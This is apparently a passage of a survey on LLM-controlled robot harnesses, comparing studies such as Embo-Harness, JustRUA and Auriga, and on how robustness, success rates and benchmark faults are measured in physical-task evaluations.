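Supporters of modules argue that robots need abilities that no single model supplies well. Fang, Yu and colleagues (2026) make this case with EMERGE-Policy, in which a main agent coordinates separate components for perceiving, predicting, acting, checking and remembering. In their view, reliability depends on both the quality of each component and how information moves between them. Some older results fit this argument. HyMeS raised a VLA's success rate by tracking what the VLA could no longer see. Li and colleagues report that ASPIRE's success rate on LIBERO-Pro rose from 14% to 62% when its coding agents received a skill library and an engine that recorded each call with images and reran repaired programs.

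Sceptics reply that a hand-made plan, tip or skill contains its designer's guess about how to do the task, and a strong model may have a better one. If so, the module takes up context and narrows the model's choices. On this view, engineers should focus on giving the model clear images and quick feedback, and add nothing else.

Both sides agree that the model needs some added modules, but they disagree about which ones. Wu and colleagues, who lean towards the second position, found that GPT-6 Astra's success rate fell from 43.3% to 20.0% when it had to output joint angles directly instead of using inverse kinematics.

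### Embo-Harness: one change at a time

Wu and colleagues began with a setup typical of VLAs. GPT-6 Astra received the instruction and two small camera images and output joint angles for 15 control steps at a time. They then varied one design choice at a time, ran each version three times on 20 simulated tabletop tasks, and used the version they preferred as the starting point for the next comparison.

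Joint angles and gripper positions worked about equally well, mostly because the model wrote code to convert between them, but gripper positions took less time. The number of control steps per movement mattered more. The model succeeded in 58.3% of trials with 8 steps, 43.3% with 15 and 21.7% with 30. It asked for movements of about the same distance regardless of the number of steps, so movements with more steps were slower and could use up the episode's step limit. When the model chose the number of steps itself, it succeeded in only 15.0% of trials.

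The table shows the later comparisons in the order of the study. Each row has 60 trials per version.

| Change | Without it | With it | Difference in trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asynchronous execution | 58.3% | 51.7% | −4 |
| Explicit plan from a separate model call | 65.0% | 61.7% | −2 |
| Twelve written reminders drawn from past failures | 65.0% | 60.0% | −3 |
| Second camera, on the wrist | 30.0% | 65.0% | +21 |
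| Images of 640 × 360 pixels instead of 224 × 126 | 65.0% | 83.3% | +11 |
| Several actions allowed in one model call | 83.3% | 90.0% | +4 |
| VLA that the model can choose to use | 90.0% | 58.3% | −19 |
| VLA whose proposals the model refines | 90.0% | 96.7% | +4 |

The last column helps readers avoid overreading the percentages. The comparison most often cited against planners, 61.7% against 65.0%, is a difference of two trials out of 60. If the trials are treated as independent, a gap must be at least roughly six to ten trials, depending on the success rate, for chance to be an unlikely explanation. Only the second camera, the sharper images and the optional VLA produce gaps that large. The results for reasoning effort also look noisy, at 58.3% for medium, 51.7% for high and 65.0% for the highest setting.

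The study's results make a large benefit from explicit plans or reminders unlikely on these tasks, though they don't show that either does harm. Both additions also made runs longer. The plan raised the average running time from 13.9 to 16.5 minutes. Asynchronous execution, which is meant to save time, raised it from 10.5 to 12.5 minutes. Wu and colleagues explain that the model had trouble predicting where the arm would be when its next movement began.

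The two VLA results are the most informative for designing a harness because they compare the same module in two roles. When GPT-6 Astra could hand over control, it let the VLA make most of the movements, including ones the VLA performed unreliably. When the VLA instead proposed a movement at every step and GPT-6 Astra corrected it before execution, the success rate was the highest in the study, though the lead over GPT-6 Astra alone could be due to chance. Wu and colleagues suggest that handing over control might also work if GPT-6 Astra knew how often the VLA succeeds.

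A further test examined why image quality matters so much. When asked for the position of the object it had to manipulate, GPT-6 Astra was wrong by 14.1 centimetres on average with small images and by 9.1 centimetres with large ones. In failed grasps, the gripper missed by 11.0 centimetres on average. The model usually identifies the right object to pick up but often doesn't locate it precisely enough.

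On all 120 tasks of the RoboLab-120 benchmark, the finished harness succeeded in 83.3% of episodes. The next best system, which also used GPT-6 Astra, reached 57.1%, and the VLA π0.5 reached 28.0%. The harness's 83.3% is lower than the results at the end of the 20-task study, perhaps because those 20 tasks guided the design choices or because they are easier. On a real arm, the harness succeeded in 15 of 20 trials and the starting set-up in 7. The harness stacked blocks and packed fruit every time, but it often missed a small tap switch or the opening of a vase.

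### JustRUA: from 29.7 to 50.3

In *JustRUA*, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) investigated why RoboDojo scores had risen so quickly. New systems tended to change several parts at once and to run on different episodes, so nobody could tell which part had helped. The researchers took the benchmark's official harness for GPT-6 Astra, which has no learned policy, and tested the popular additions in a single framework.

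The test set has 111 episodes covering all 42 RoboDojo tasks. The 23 tasks with the least predictable scores run on four layouts each, and the other 19 run on one. Scores range from 0 to 100 and include partial credit, so they are higher than success rates. The table shows the changes the researchers kept, each added to the ones above it.

| Version | Score | Success rate | Cost per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
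| Official harness | 29.7 | 22.5% | Not reported |
| Full episode history, run in Codex | 34.7 | 27.1% | $3.76 |
| Each motion stops after 20 control steps | 38.0 | 31.0% | $4.94 |
| Compact robot readings | 39.8 | 33.3% | $5.51 |
| Depth predicted from the camera images | 42.4 | 35.4% | $7.74 |
| Coordinate solving in code, no limit on decisions | 50.3 | 43.3% | $12.53 |

The success rate in the first row comes from the official evaluation of 2,100 episodes. The costs come from 42 of the 111 episodes and are lower bounds, because they assume the model's provider bills all repeated input at its reduced rate.

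The 20-step limit guards against a fault in the motion planner, which occasionally returned a plan that swept the arm across the table. In the official harness, the arm completed the sweep before the model received another image. With the limit, the arm stops after about 0.8 seconds and the model can correct it. Most of the gain was on precision tasks.

The robot readings show the model how far the fingers actually closed and how hard they are pressing. Without them, it has only the opening it commanded. The format of the readings also mattered. When the harness sent the same kind of data as long structured text, 38% of the episodes reviewed grew so long that Codex had to compress the conversation.

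Depth images cut the number of empty grasps, in which the gripper closed on nothing, from 41 to 16 over 42 episodes. The predicted distances were wrong by tens of centimetres, but they put surfaces in the right order from near to far, which seems to have been enough. Exact depth from the simulator reduced empty grasps by almost the same amount, to 17.

In the last step, the model could write code that calculated an object's position from pixel positions and the camera's calibration. Of the 132 programs it ran in the reviewed episodes, 123 did this kind of geometry. This step brought the largest gain, but the cause of the gain is the least certain because Wang and colleagues removed the limit of 100 model decisions at the same time. The score rose most on long tasks and memory tasks, which need many decisions. Within the first 100 decisions, failed grasps and placements were about as common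 as they were after the earlier step that added depth. Much of the gain may therefore come from the extra decisions.

The improvements raised the cost per episode to 3.3 times that of the version with full history alone. Dividing cost by success rate, the cost per success rose from roughly $14 to $29.

### What JustRUA left out

Named skills did not help the model. Wang and colleagues gave it operations such as "pick", "handover" and "adjust view", all built on the basic movement command, and it scored 34.6, against 38.0 with plain target positions. It used the skills in most of its calls, moved its cameras more than three times as often and dropped more objects. It also scored lower (33.9) when it had to specify each movement relative to the gripper's current position, which requires an extra subtraction.

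Allowing several movements per decision raised the score to 42.0, which seems to agree with the Embo-Harness result. But most of the gain came from six episodes that had previously run out of decisions. Without their improvement, the score would have been 39.4.

Without any reused experience, the model scored 38.0. It scored 39.9 with sixteen images from a successful episode, 35.2 with a written record of the same episode, and 37.0 with a skill library that a coding agent wrote and revised over five rounds. The library reduced empty grasps from 47 to 33, but the tasks then failed for other reasons. In one task, the robot had to flip a tile and add it to a row, which one arm can't do alone. With a demonstration, the model learned to pass the tile to the other arm, but it then knocked the row over and scored zero.

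These results are weaker evidence against the usefulness of experience than they appear. Each version ran only once, and Wang and colleagues estimate that the score has a standard deviation of 2.6 points. If the errors are independent, two runs of the same system would typically differ by three or four points. Wang and colleagues kept the robot readings, which raised the score by 1.8 points, but rejected the demonstration images, which raised it by 1.9, mainly because it would be unfair to use demonstrations from the tasks being scored. The agent that wrote the library also practised each task only once, while systems that report clear gains practise many times.

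### Does the model need its full history?

The two studies' findings on memory appear to conflict. JustRUA's score rose by five points when the model kept every image from the episode, but Wu and colleagues report similar performance after removing old images.

The tasks probably explain part of this. With full history, the score on RoboDojo's memory tasks rose from 43.0 to 52.5, while the precision score fell slightly. RoboLab-120's tabletop tasks test visual, relational and procedural reasoning, and in many of them the current image probably shows what remains to be done. GPT-6 Astra also had the whole episode in its context when it scored high on RoboMME, another memory test.

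The studies also changed different things. JustRUA moved the control loop into Codex and restored the old images. The move alone didn't help, so Wang and colleagues credit the gain to the combination. Wu and colleagues removed images from a harness that already worked well and used the highest reasoning effort.

If an episode fits in the context, keeping its history can cost less than trimming it, though trimming may save time. Providers charge less for input that repeats the beginning of an earlier request, and removing old images breaks that repetition. In Embo-Harness, removing them cut the share of input billed at the lower rate from over 95% to about 25% and raised the number of full-price tokens seven- or eightfold.

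### Systems that add more parts

The strongest recent case for modules comes from the *Auriga Technical Report* (2026) by StellarEdge AI. The team first measured how much of GPT-6 Astra's failure on RoboDojo came from its decisions. When the model could move objects directly along a path it chose, without using the arm, it succeeded in 76.2% of 210 episodes. With the official harness and the arm, it succeeded 22.5% of the time. The model mostly chose the right object and destination, but the arm then missed the grasp or hit something on the way.

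Auriga adds modules between the model's decision and the arm's movement. The model specifies where the fingers should touch and how precisely they must arrive. The harness plans the whole movement and draws it on the camera image while the simulator waits. If the model accepts the plan, the arm follows it exactly. If the hand ends a stage farther from its target than permitted (1 centimetre by default), the harness stops the arm and returns the measured error with new images. The model then decides how to recover.

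With this harness, the success rate was 59.2% on the same 210 episodes and 57.7% on the full evaluation of 6,300 episodes. Auriga used a higher reasoning effort than the official harness, but that probably explains little of the difference, since higher effort did not raise the score in JustRUA. The team wrote no task-specific code, but the modules may suit this benchmark particularly well because the team developed Auriga over 13 versions by studying failures on RoboDojo's own tasks.

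In an ablation, the team removed the camera calibration, the estimates of object positions and the tool for geometric calculations, and successes fell from 46 to 30 out of 50. This drop is too large to put down to chance. The other two studies also suggest that measurements matter, since Wu and colleagues found large position errors and Wang and colleagues found that depth prevented empty grasps.

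Auriga, which has no vision-language-action model (VLA), succeeded in 73.2% of episodes on RoboCasa365, a benchmark of simulated kitchens. Two agents that used the same model as Auriga but relied on a VLA for physical contact reached 59.2% and 56.4%. The VLA alone completed only 30.0%, so it may have held them back. The benchmark's software also provides the code that checks whether each task succeeded, which would not be available in a real kitchen. A good learned policy can still be valuable. On RoboDojo's precision tasks, an agent with a world-action model, GO-3 Nano Preview, succeeded 76.0% of the time, compared with 38.5% for Auriga.

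In EMERGE-Policy, the modules make more of the decisions. A learned model, Cosmos Policy, proposes five movements and predicts the camera images that would follow each one. An evaluation module scores the predictions, and the robot carries out the movement with the highest score. Other agents monitor the movement and check the result. Fang and colleagues tested the system with these parts removed one at a time on LIBERO-Plus, a version of the LIBERO tasks with changed lighting, cameras, layouts and wording.

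| Version of EMERGE-Policy | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Complete system | 93.9% |
| Without the monitoring and verification agents | 91.2% |
| Without the predicted images | 88.3% |
| Without the evaluation module | 85.6% |

The third row probably involves a second change, because in every condition its results match those of a version that used the VLA π0.5 instead of Cosmos Policy. Comparisons with outside systems are also uneven. Cosmos Policy alone succeeded in 82.2% of episodes, but EMERGE-Policy's planner had five extra cameras and more steps per episode. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that they still need to compare their team of agents with a single agent that has the same cameras, tools and limits.

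*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), another study of GPT-6 Astra, also found that feedback helped more than planning. The baseline scored 22.78. A planning sub-agent raised the score to 26.03 and a feedback sub-agent raised it to 30.00, but an execution sub-agent lowered it to 21.56.

### Letting software search for the design

Designers usually choose modules by intuition. In *Automating the Design of Embodied Agent Architectures*, Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2026) had coding agents choose them instead. The team represented each robot agent as a graph of connected modules. Claude Opus 4.7 edited the graph, ran the new version in simulation and used the results to plan its next edit. The researchers tried three search methods on four published agents, most of which ran on the small model GPT-5-mini.

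The clearest success was MapGPT, which follows spoken-style route instructions through buildings. On episodes not used in the search, its success rate rose from 39.4% to between 44.4% and 46.0%, depending on the search method. Zhou and colleagues then added individual edits to the original agent. In the two designs they examined, most of the gain came from one edit, which made the agent ignore small, noisy differences in elevation when processing its observations. Two search methods had found versions of this edit independently. New decision rules made almost no difference, and adding tags to the agent's history lowered the success rate by 3.6 points.

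One edited version of another navigation agent, SmartWay, gained 4.0 points during the search but lost 9.0 points on new episodes. A step that took a vote among three samples from the model caused most of the loss. A different search gave SmartWay access to the simulator's measurement of the distance to the goal. This raised the score, but a real robot would not have that measurement, and Zhou and colleagues excluded the design.

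On two real robots, MapGPT succeeded in 18 of 48 episodes without the observation edit and in 24 with one version of it, a difference that could be due to chance. Two edits to an agent that answers questions about its surroundings had no visible effect on real robots, although they had seemed to help slightly in simulation.

### Why a path of kept choices hides interactions

In both Embo-Harness and JustRUA, the researchers test a change, keep it if they like the result, and test the next change on top of it. This shows whether a module helps the system they have at that point, but it can't show how the modules affect one another.

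Take two modules, A and B, and let S be the score with the modules in brackets switched on. Their interaction is the part of the joint effect that their separate effects don't explain:

```
interaction = S(A, B) − S(A) − S(B) + S(none)
```

An experiment that adds module A and then module B measures performance with neither module, with A alone, and with both. It doesn't measure performance with B alone, so readers can't calculate the interaction between the modules. B might have produced the same gain without A, or its gain might depend entirely on A.

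Fang and colleagues removed EMERGE-Policy's evaluation module at two different points. Removing it from the complete system lowered the success rate by 8.3 points, but removing it last, after the predicted images and the checking agents, lowered the rate by only 2.2 points. The module mainly scores predicted images, so its contribution depends largely on whether the system still has them.

The results of Zhou and colleagues hint at an interaction in the opposite direction. Three edits to MapGPT changed its success rate by +5.2, −0.2 and −3.6 points when added separately, a total of +1.4, but adding all three together raised it by 6.6 points. The history tags, one of the three edits, may help only in combination with the others, although noise between runs could also produce a gap of this size.

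The order of the tests matters for the modules that JustRUA left out. Wang and colleagues tested the skill library before they added depth images. Depth might make the library redundant, since both reduce empty grasps, or more useful, since some of the library's operations require the hand to be within 2 millimetres of its target. Similarly, Wu and colleagues tested explicit plans and reminders with small images, when the model was often wrong about where things were. Even a good plan would have helped little then, because the arm could still miss the object.

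Testing every combination of JustRUA's five kept changes would take 32 versions and 3,552 episodes, and would cost about $13,000 to $45,000 at the reported costs per episode. A cheaper test would start from the final version and remove each change in turn, which takes five more runs. This would show which changes still help the final version, though it wouldn't reveal every interaction between them.

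### Weaker models and later ones

Embo-Harness, JustRUA and Auriga all rely on GPT-6 Astra, so their results may not hold for other models. At one stage, Wu and colleagues ran GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra in their harness, where the two models succeeded in 40.0% and 38.3% of trials, compared with 58.3% for GPT-6 Astra at the same reasoning effort. This shows that weaker models do worse in the same harness, but not whether a written plan would have helped them.

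Experiments with weaker models suggest that the benefit of an added module may depend on how strong the model is. Enforcing a stored plan helped GPT-OSS-20B but not GPT-4o. A structured memory helped GPT-5.4-mini, while raw images made its performance worse. Weak models seem to need the relevant information selected for them, but strong models can often find it in the full record.

A better harness can also narrow the gap between models. Li and colleagues cite an open-weight model that scored 31.39 in a newer harness, slightly above GPT-6 Astra's 28.97 in the official RoboDojo harness. The two scores come from different sets of episodes, so the ranking could be wrong.

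Yao and colleagues consider it an open question whether one model can use another's stored experience. In at least one case, though, GPT-5.6-sol did better with a skill library written by Claude Opus 5 than with its own.

As models improve, the modules that still help will probably be those that supply information the model can't get from its other inputs. Better reasoning won't let a model read the force on a fingertip from an image that doesn't show it. Written reminders are more likely to become unnecessary, since a better model may already know what they contain. Depth prediction is somewhere in between. It uses images the model already has, so a model that judges distance better might not need it.

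Newer models such as GPT-6.2 Astra are already available, and finding out whether the added modules still help them will require repeating these comparisons. At JustRUA's prices, one run of its final version on the 111 episodes costs about $1,400.

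## How robustness is measured in physical tasks

A robot that reliably picks up a red mug from one spot on the counter may miss it when somebody moves it ten centimetres. Robustness means continuing to succeed despite such changes, and on repeated attempts. Ide, Nishizawa and colleagues (2026), in *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties*, write the success rate as a function of both the model m and the test conditions c:

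```
S(m, c) = E[Y | m, c],   Y ∈ {0, 1}
```

Y is 1 if an episode succeeds and 0 if it fails, and E is the average over many episodes. The conditions include the starting positions, the exact wording of the instruction, and how many actions the robot carries out before it takes in new images. Changing any of these can change the score, even with the same model.

### Five measures

The success rate is the most common measure. When a test has several tasks, researchers usually average within each task first and then across tasks, so that a task with many episodes doesn't dominate. *Sharing Corrections across Tasks* (2026) gives the formula, where T is the number of tasks, nₘ is the number of episodes of task m, and s is 1 for a success:

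```
SR = (1/T) Σₘ (1/nₘ) Σᵢ sₘᵢ
```

Partial credit gives points for finishing some stages of a task. It separates a robot that drops the mug at the desk from one that never finds the kitchen, but it can rank systems differently from the success rate. In JustRUA, for example, Wang and colleagues recorded a partial-credit score of 39.9 and a success rate of 35.8% with images of a successful episode, compared with 42.0 and 30.8% with several movements per decision.

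The third measure is the chance of succeeding on all k repeats. This matters when comparing, for example, two hypothetical systems that fetch a mug in ten kitchens. System A has an 80% chance of success on any attempt in any kitchen. System B always succeeds in eight kitchens and always fails in the other two.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 80% | 80% |
| Success on all of five attempts in one kitchen | 33% | 80% |
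| At least one success in five attempts | 99.97% | 80% |

System A is better if a failed attempt does no harm and the robot can try again, while System B is better for someone who wants a mug every morning and has one of the eight kitchens where it works. Evaluators can't distinguish the two systems from one attempt per kitchen, so they need to repeat the task from the same starting state.

Estimating this measure takes some care. If 8 of 10 attempts succeed in a kitchen, raising 0.8 to the fifth power gives 33%, but this method overestimates on average because the 80% is itself uncertain. An unbiased estimate counts the sets of five attempts that contain only successes. With s successes in n attempts, it is:

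```
C(s, k) / C(n, k) = C(8, 5) / C(10, 5) = 56 / 252 ≈ 22%
```

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n.

To measure performance under perturbation, researchers compare the same system before and after a deliberate change, such as moving an object or rewording an instruction. Cost per episode covers the model's tokens and, ideally, the robot's time and any human help. At $1 per attempt, Systems A and B both cost $1.25 per success on average, but in two kitchens System B never delivers a mug, however many attempts it makes. Li and colleagues find that studies of robot-programming agents rarely report the cost, the variation between runs or the error rate of the method used to judge success.

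### What the main tests vary

*EmbodiedBench* (2025) is an early broad test for models that accept images. Its 1,128 tasks, set in four simulated environments, range from following household instructions to directly controlling a robot arm. GPT-4o, the best model on the arm tasks at the time, averaged 28.9% on them. Current tests put more weight on precise movement and on changes to the scene.

| Test | Tasks | What changes | Scoring |
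|---|---|---|---|
| RoboDojo | 42 simulated tasks for two arms | Object layouts, 50 per task | 0 to 100, with partial credit |
| LIBERO-Pro | 40 simulated tasks for one arm | Wording, positions, objects, surroundings or the task itself | Success or failure |
| RoboLab-120 | 120 simulated tabletop tasks | The kind of reasoning: visual, relational or procedural | Success or failure |
| AA-Robotics-Sim | 10 simulated tasks for a humanoid | Room, lighting, layout and task details | 0 to 100, with partial credit |

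RoboDojo divides its tasks into five equally weighted groups: generalization, precision, long-horizon, memory and open. On many tasks, a partial result scores at most 50, so a near miss can lower an episode's score by 50 points or more. JustRUA therefore ran extra episodes on the least predictable tasks.

LIBERO-Pro modifies LIBERO, an older set of tasks that many VLAs now solve more than 95% of the time. *Semantic Anchoring for Robotic Action Representations* (2026) lists five kinds of change in LIBERO-Pro: paraphrasing the instruction, swapping objects, changing the task, changing the environment and replacing objects. These changes can reveal that a policy has memorized a movement.

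RoboLab-120 provides no training demonstrations, so it is a cleaner test of a general-purpose model than a benchmark whose training examples closely resemble the test. Trained policies also lose the advantage they have on benchmarks that let them train on the tested tasks.

### AA-Robotics-Sim and the meaning of 61 out of 100

Artificial Analysis gives each model control of a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. The model gets five practice episodes on a task, then starts each of the ten scored episodes with a fresh copy of its notes and code.

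| Task | Condition for success |
|---|---|
| Toy piano | The last key presses match the given melody |
| Chess | The board shows Black's mate in one, with the hand open |
| Abacus | The beads show the correct sum |
| Box to shelf | The box rests on the right shelf, with the hands away |
| Dishwasher | The dish rests in the rack, with the hands away |
| Laundry | Every piece is in the drum |
| Conveyor | The part is fully seated on the cart, with the hand open |
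| Pour-over coffee | At least 150 ml passes through the dripper, with at most 5% spilled |
| Watering plants | Every pot gets at least 60 ml, with at most 20% spilled |
| Navigation | The robot reaches the goal without moving a package |

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. With partial credit, their scores were 71.0, 57.5 and 53.7. Partial credit narrows GPT-6.2 Astra's lead over Claude Fable 5.2 because both models averaged roughly 25 points per failed episode and Claude Fable 5.2 failed more often.

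Every model completed every navigation episode, but no model finished with any laundry in the washing machine, and only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes across all models.

If the 100 episodes were independent, the uncertainty in GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate would follow from a standard formula:

```
standard error = √(0.61 × 0.39 / 100) ≈ 0.049
95% interval   ≈ 0.61 ± 1.96 × 0.049 ≈ 0.51 to 0.71
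```

The Wilson interval, which is more accurate for small samples and extreme rates, runs from 51% to 70%. The 18-point lead over Claude Fable 5.2 has an interval of about 4 to 32 points. The two-episode gap between Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Sol is far too small to rank them.

However, the episodes are grouped by task, with ten per task. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 40 episodes of the piano, abacus, conveyor and navigation tasks, and in none of the laundry episodes. The remaining 21 successes came from the other five tasks. Another abacus episode would therefore add almost no information about how the model would handle a different task, such as making a bed.

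For predicting success on new tasks of this general kind, the sample size is ten, because each task's success rate counts as one observation. The resulting interval is 35% to 87% if the five remaining tasks each had a success rate of 42%, and wider if their rates varied around that average. The calculation also treats the ten tasks as a random sample of household and factory work, although Artificial Analysis chose them.

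For new scenes of the same ten tasks, grouping episodes by task instead shrinks the margin of error from about 10 percentage points to 7 or less, because results on half of the tasks hardly varied. But all ten scored episodes of a task depend on notes from the same practice session, so one useful discovery during practice could improve all ten. Measuring how much the score depends on such luck would require repeating the practice sessions as well as the scored episodes.

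A similar problem arises when researchers reuse starting states. *Sharing Corrections across Tasks* reports 100 episodes per LIBERO task and states that these are two passes over 50 starting states. For a policy that behaves like System B, the second pass adds almost no new information.

### Equal scores under standard conditions

Ide and colleagues found that in six of the ten tasks in LIBERO-Object, one of four task groups in the standard LIBERO test, the target object is in exactly the same place in all 50 starting states. Those places are within a millimetre of where the objects stood in the training demonstrations, so a policy can score well simply by returning to a familiar spot.

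The researchers moved the target 4 to 12 centimetres and left everything else unchanged. To avoid positions that no policy could handle, they kept only those where a separate VLA succeeded at least 75% of the time. Success at the new positions was no higher when they used other reference models, so the choice of reference model didn't explain the result.

| Conditions | X-VLA | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
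| Standard positions, each model's default settings | 99.0% | 85.7% |
| Standard positions, ten actions between observations | 97.8% | 98.2% |
| Moved target, ten actions between observations | 22.1% | 89.5% |

By default, X-VLA carries out 30 actions before it receives new images, and π0.5 carries out 50. Changing that setting removes X-VLA's lead, and moving the object gives π0.5 a 67-point lead. A harness designer who chose a VLA from the first row of the table would probably choose the wrong one for a kitchen where people move things.

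Further training can also reduce robustness without affecting the standard score. When Ide and colleagues trained π0.5 further on one task, its success rate stayed at 100% at the standard positions but fell from 93.3% to 34.7% at the moved positions.

The wording of the instruction mattered mainly for SmolVLA, a small model tested in two versions. Adding two ordinary words that didn't change the task lowered one version's success rate by 76 points. Both versions could switch to a different task when given its instruction, so the drop doesn't mean that they ignored language.

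### Assigning blame to a module

Four common methods for identifying which module caused a robot to fail can give different results. Suppose a robot has to bring a mug, and its detector finds the mug in 80% of episodes while its gripper independently holds it in 50%. Out of 100 episodes, 40 succeed. In another 40 only the gripper fails, in 10 only the detector fails, and in 10 both would fail.

| Method | Detector | Gripper |
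|---|---|---|
| Remove the module (ablation) | 40 successes lost | 40 successes lost |
| Replace it with a perfect one | 10 successes gained | 40 successes gained |
| Inject faults into 20% of the cases it gets right | 8 successes lost | 8 successes lost |
| Label each failed episode by its first error | 20 failures | 40 failures |

Ablation shows whether a system needs a module. A robot needs both a detector and a gripper, so equal losses from removing them don't mean that both deserve the same effort. An ablation can also remove more than it appears to. For example, removing MALLVI's checker also removed the recovery steps that depended on it.

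Replacing a module with a perfect one helps show which modules to improve. In JustRUA, the score was 46.0 with exact depth from the simulator and 42.4 with predicted depth. Better depth prediction might have added three or four points at that stage, although differences of this size are close to the noise between runs.

A perfect replacement for a module may do more than any real module could. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) describes a script that reads the instruction, gets the exact object positions from the simulator and performs the pick-and-place. It scored 90 out of 100 on a set of LIBERO-Pro tasks on which π0.5 scored 11%. This shows that the tasks are possible, but because the script replaces perception, language understanding and movement together, it doesn't show which of them π0.5 lacks.

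Fault injection measures how well a system tolerates a particular error. The result depends on whether the injected errors resemble real ones, and the random failures in AEROS may not. In the invented robot above, injecting faults into the modules at equal rates causes equal losses, even though the gripper is the weaker module.

Labelling failed episodes takes little work, but the results depend on who labels them and what the record contains. For JustRUA, GPT-6.1 Sol reviewed videos and action logs and counted only visible events, such as a gripper closing on nothing. These counts are more reliable than judgements about causes, such as the failure labels in EmbodiedExploreGym. However, they don't identify the cause of a failure, since an empty grasp could result from a bad position estimate, a bad plan or a slipping object.

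All four methods work better when the original and the changed system start from the same states. *Sharing Corrections across Tasks* sorts such pairs into four groups: rescued, kept, harmed and still failed. The effect of the change on the success rate is then:

```
effect = (rescued − harmed) / N
```

In EBench, giving GPT-6 Astra access to π0.5 turned failure into success in 91 of 510 episodes and success into failure in 59, a net gain of 6.3 percentage points. Comparing each episode with and without access gives a 95% margin of error of about 4.7 points. If the same success rates had come from unrelated episodes, the margin would be 6.1 points, barely smaller than the gain. An engineer can also see from the counts that 59 episodes are worth examining, which the average gain does not show.

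### Faults in the tests

A test can also assign blame to the wrong system because the test itself is faulty. Wang, Ung and colleagues (2026), in *RoboPlayground*, define a test task by its objects A, distribution of starting states ρ₀, success condition G, instruction ℓ and a set of paraphrases V:

```
T = (A, ρ₀, G, ℓ, V)
```

Two tasks with the same instruction can produce different scores if one permits a larger position error or checks success at a different moment. Many faults are mismatches between the agent's language model, memory, planner and tools.

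The LIBERO-Pro benchmark had a serious mismatch between the instructions it gave policies and the goals it scored them on. When the benchmark changed a task, it wrote the new instruction into the task's definition file, but the released code took the instruction from the file name, which hadn't changed. A policy could receive the instruction "turn on the stove" while the success check required the stove to be off. The maintainers have acknowledged the fault, according to *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*.

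*RoboDuo* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested π0.5 with the correct instructions. On the official leaderboard, π0.5 scores between 0% and 1% on the four groups of changed tasks.

| LIBERO-Pro group, changed tasks | Leaderboard | Correct instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 1.0% | 60.6% |
| Object | 1.0% | 25.2% |
| Goal | 0.0% | 24.2% |
| Long | 1.0% | 11.2% |

The correction may not explain the whole increase, because the researchers used their own trained version of π0.5. That version also scored 63.6% on one test where only positions changed, compared with 20.0% on the leaderboard. *RageVLA* (2026) cites a cleaner comparison using the public version of π0.5. With the correct instructions, the model's success rate rose from 4% to 26% on changed tasks and stayed at 96% on paraphrased instructions.

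Because of this fault, a new agent that receives the right instructions will look much better than a baseline copied from the leaderboard, even if its planner and tools add nothing. The environment changes are also hard to compare between studies, because the public release lacks the files for them. *RageVLA* had to generate its own.

In *Faster and Better?*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) audited seven robot benchmarks and found 22 bugs and four design weaknesses. They began with the suspicious finding that methods that speed up a policy by approximating it sometimes beat the original. On one LIBERO-Pro task, fixing the bugs raised the original policy's success rate by 52.8 points and moved it from last place to first.

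Some success checks were too strict. In a shoe-placing task on the RoboTwin benchmark, the instruction was only to put the shoe on the mat, but the check also required the toe to point a certain way. After the check was corrected, the original policy's success rate rose from 65% to 74%, while the faster version's rose only from 68% to 69%.

Other success checks were too lenient. In a task to put a bottle in a bin, a robot could knock the bottle off the table and let it roll into the accepted area. When Chen and colleagues also required the gripper to be above the bin shortly before the bottle fell, the success rate of one faster version dropped from 28% to 22%, while the original's stayed at 24%. A lenient check can therefore rank a less careful system higher.

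Similar problems affect tests of language-model agents. In OpenRUA, one of the systems that Li and colleagues survey, about a quarter of failed episodes involved a missing or contradictory success condition. Correcting these conditions wouldn't necessarily turn all of those episodes into successes, because the robot may also have failed for other reasons. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* describes a task from another benchmark in which the robot must put three condiments in a box, but the success check also requires two bottles to stand upright, which the instruction never mentions.

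RoboDojo also has at least one faulty task. The instruction tells the robot to put the remaining objects in a drawer, but there are no such objects on the table. In RoboMME, correcting only the prompt changed two tasks from mostly failing to almost always succeeding.

Reusing a random seed, the number meant to reproduce a scene, doesn't always produce the same scene. Chen and colleagues found that RoboTwin could place clutter differently depending on how many episodes had already run, and that RoboCasa could generate different scenes for the same trial number. Researchers who pair episodes by seed or trial number in these benchmarks may therefore be comparing results from different scenes.

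### From simulators to real robots

Even a correct simulation can give a robot advantages that disappear on hardware. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?*, which a joint research team published through SenseNova, tests GPT-6 Astra on 12 benchmarks and eight physical robots. In the simulations, the model first studied successful demonstrations, where available, and wrote its own notes and code. The team also allowed up to ten times the official number of action steps on most benchmarks.

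With notes and a higher step limit, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 81.9% of RoboDojo episodes, about three times its rate with the same notes under the official limit. Longer episodes gave it time to detect and correct mistakes, but they took more than three hours on average. RoboDojo's standard limits allow 8 to 76 seconds of robot movement, while the model's computation averaged 55 minutes.

On the physical robots, the model had no demonstrations. It received written information about the robot and sometimes advice on the task. It normally had an hour per trial, and a person judged the result.

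| Task on physical robots | Successes |
|---|---|
| Picking up and placing rigid objects | 17 of 18 |
| Folding cloth (one arm) | 2 of 4 |
| Inserting a plug (three robots) | 0 of 11 |
| Navigating and searching (one mobile robot) | 9 of 23 |

The samples are small, but the contrast between pick-and-place and plug insertion is clear. The 95% Wilson interval is 74% to 99% for pick-and-place (17 of 18) and 0% to 26% for plug insertion (0 of 11). The pick-and-place results also match those from the team's simulations.

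The 81.9% result and these results come from different tasks, with different available examples and time limits, so the difference between them doesn't measure the gap between simulation and reality. Measuring that gap would require running the same tasks with the same information and time limits in both settings. The physical trials show why extra attempts are less useful on hardware. Some robots shut down after hitting a table or jamming a joint. One hand reached 62 °C during repeated grasps, which interrupted the attempt, and an overheated torso ended both runs of a flower-collecting task.

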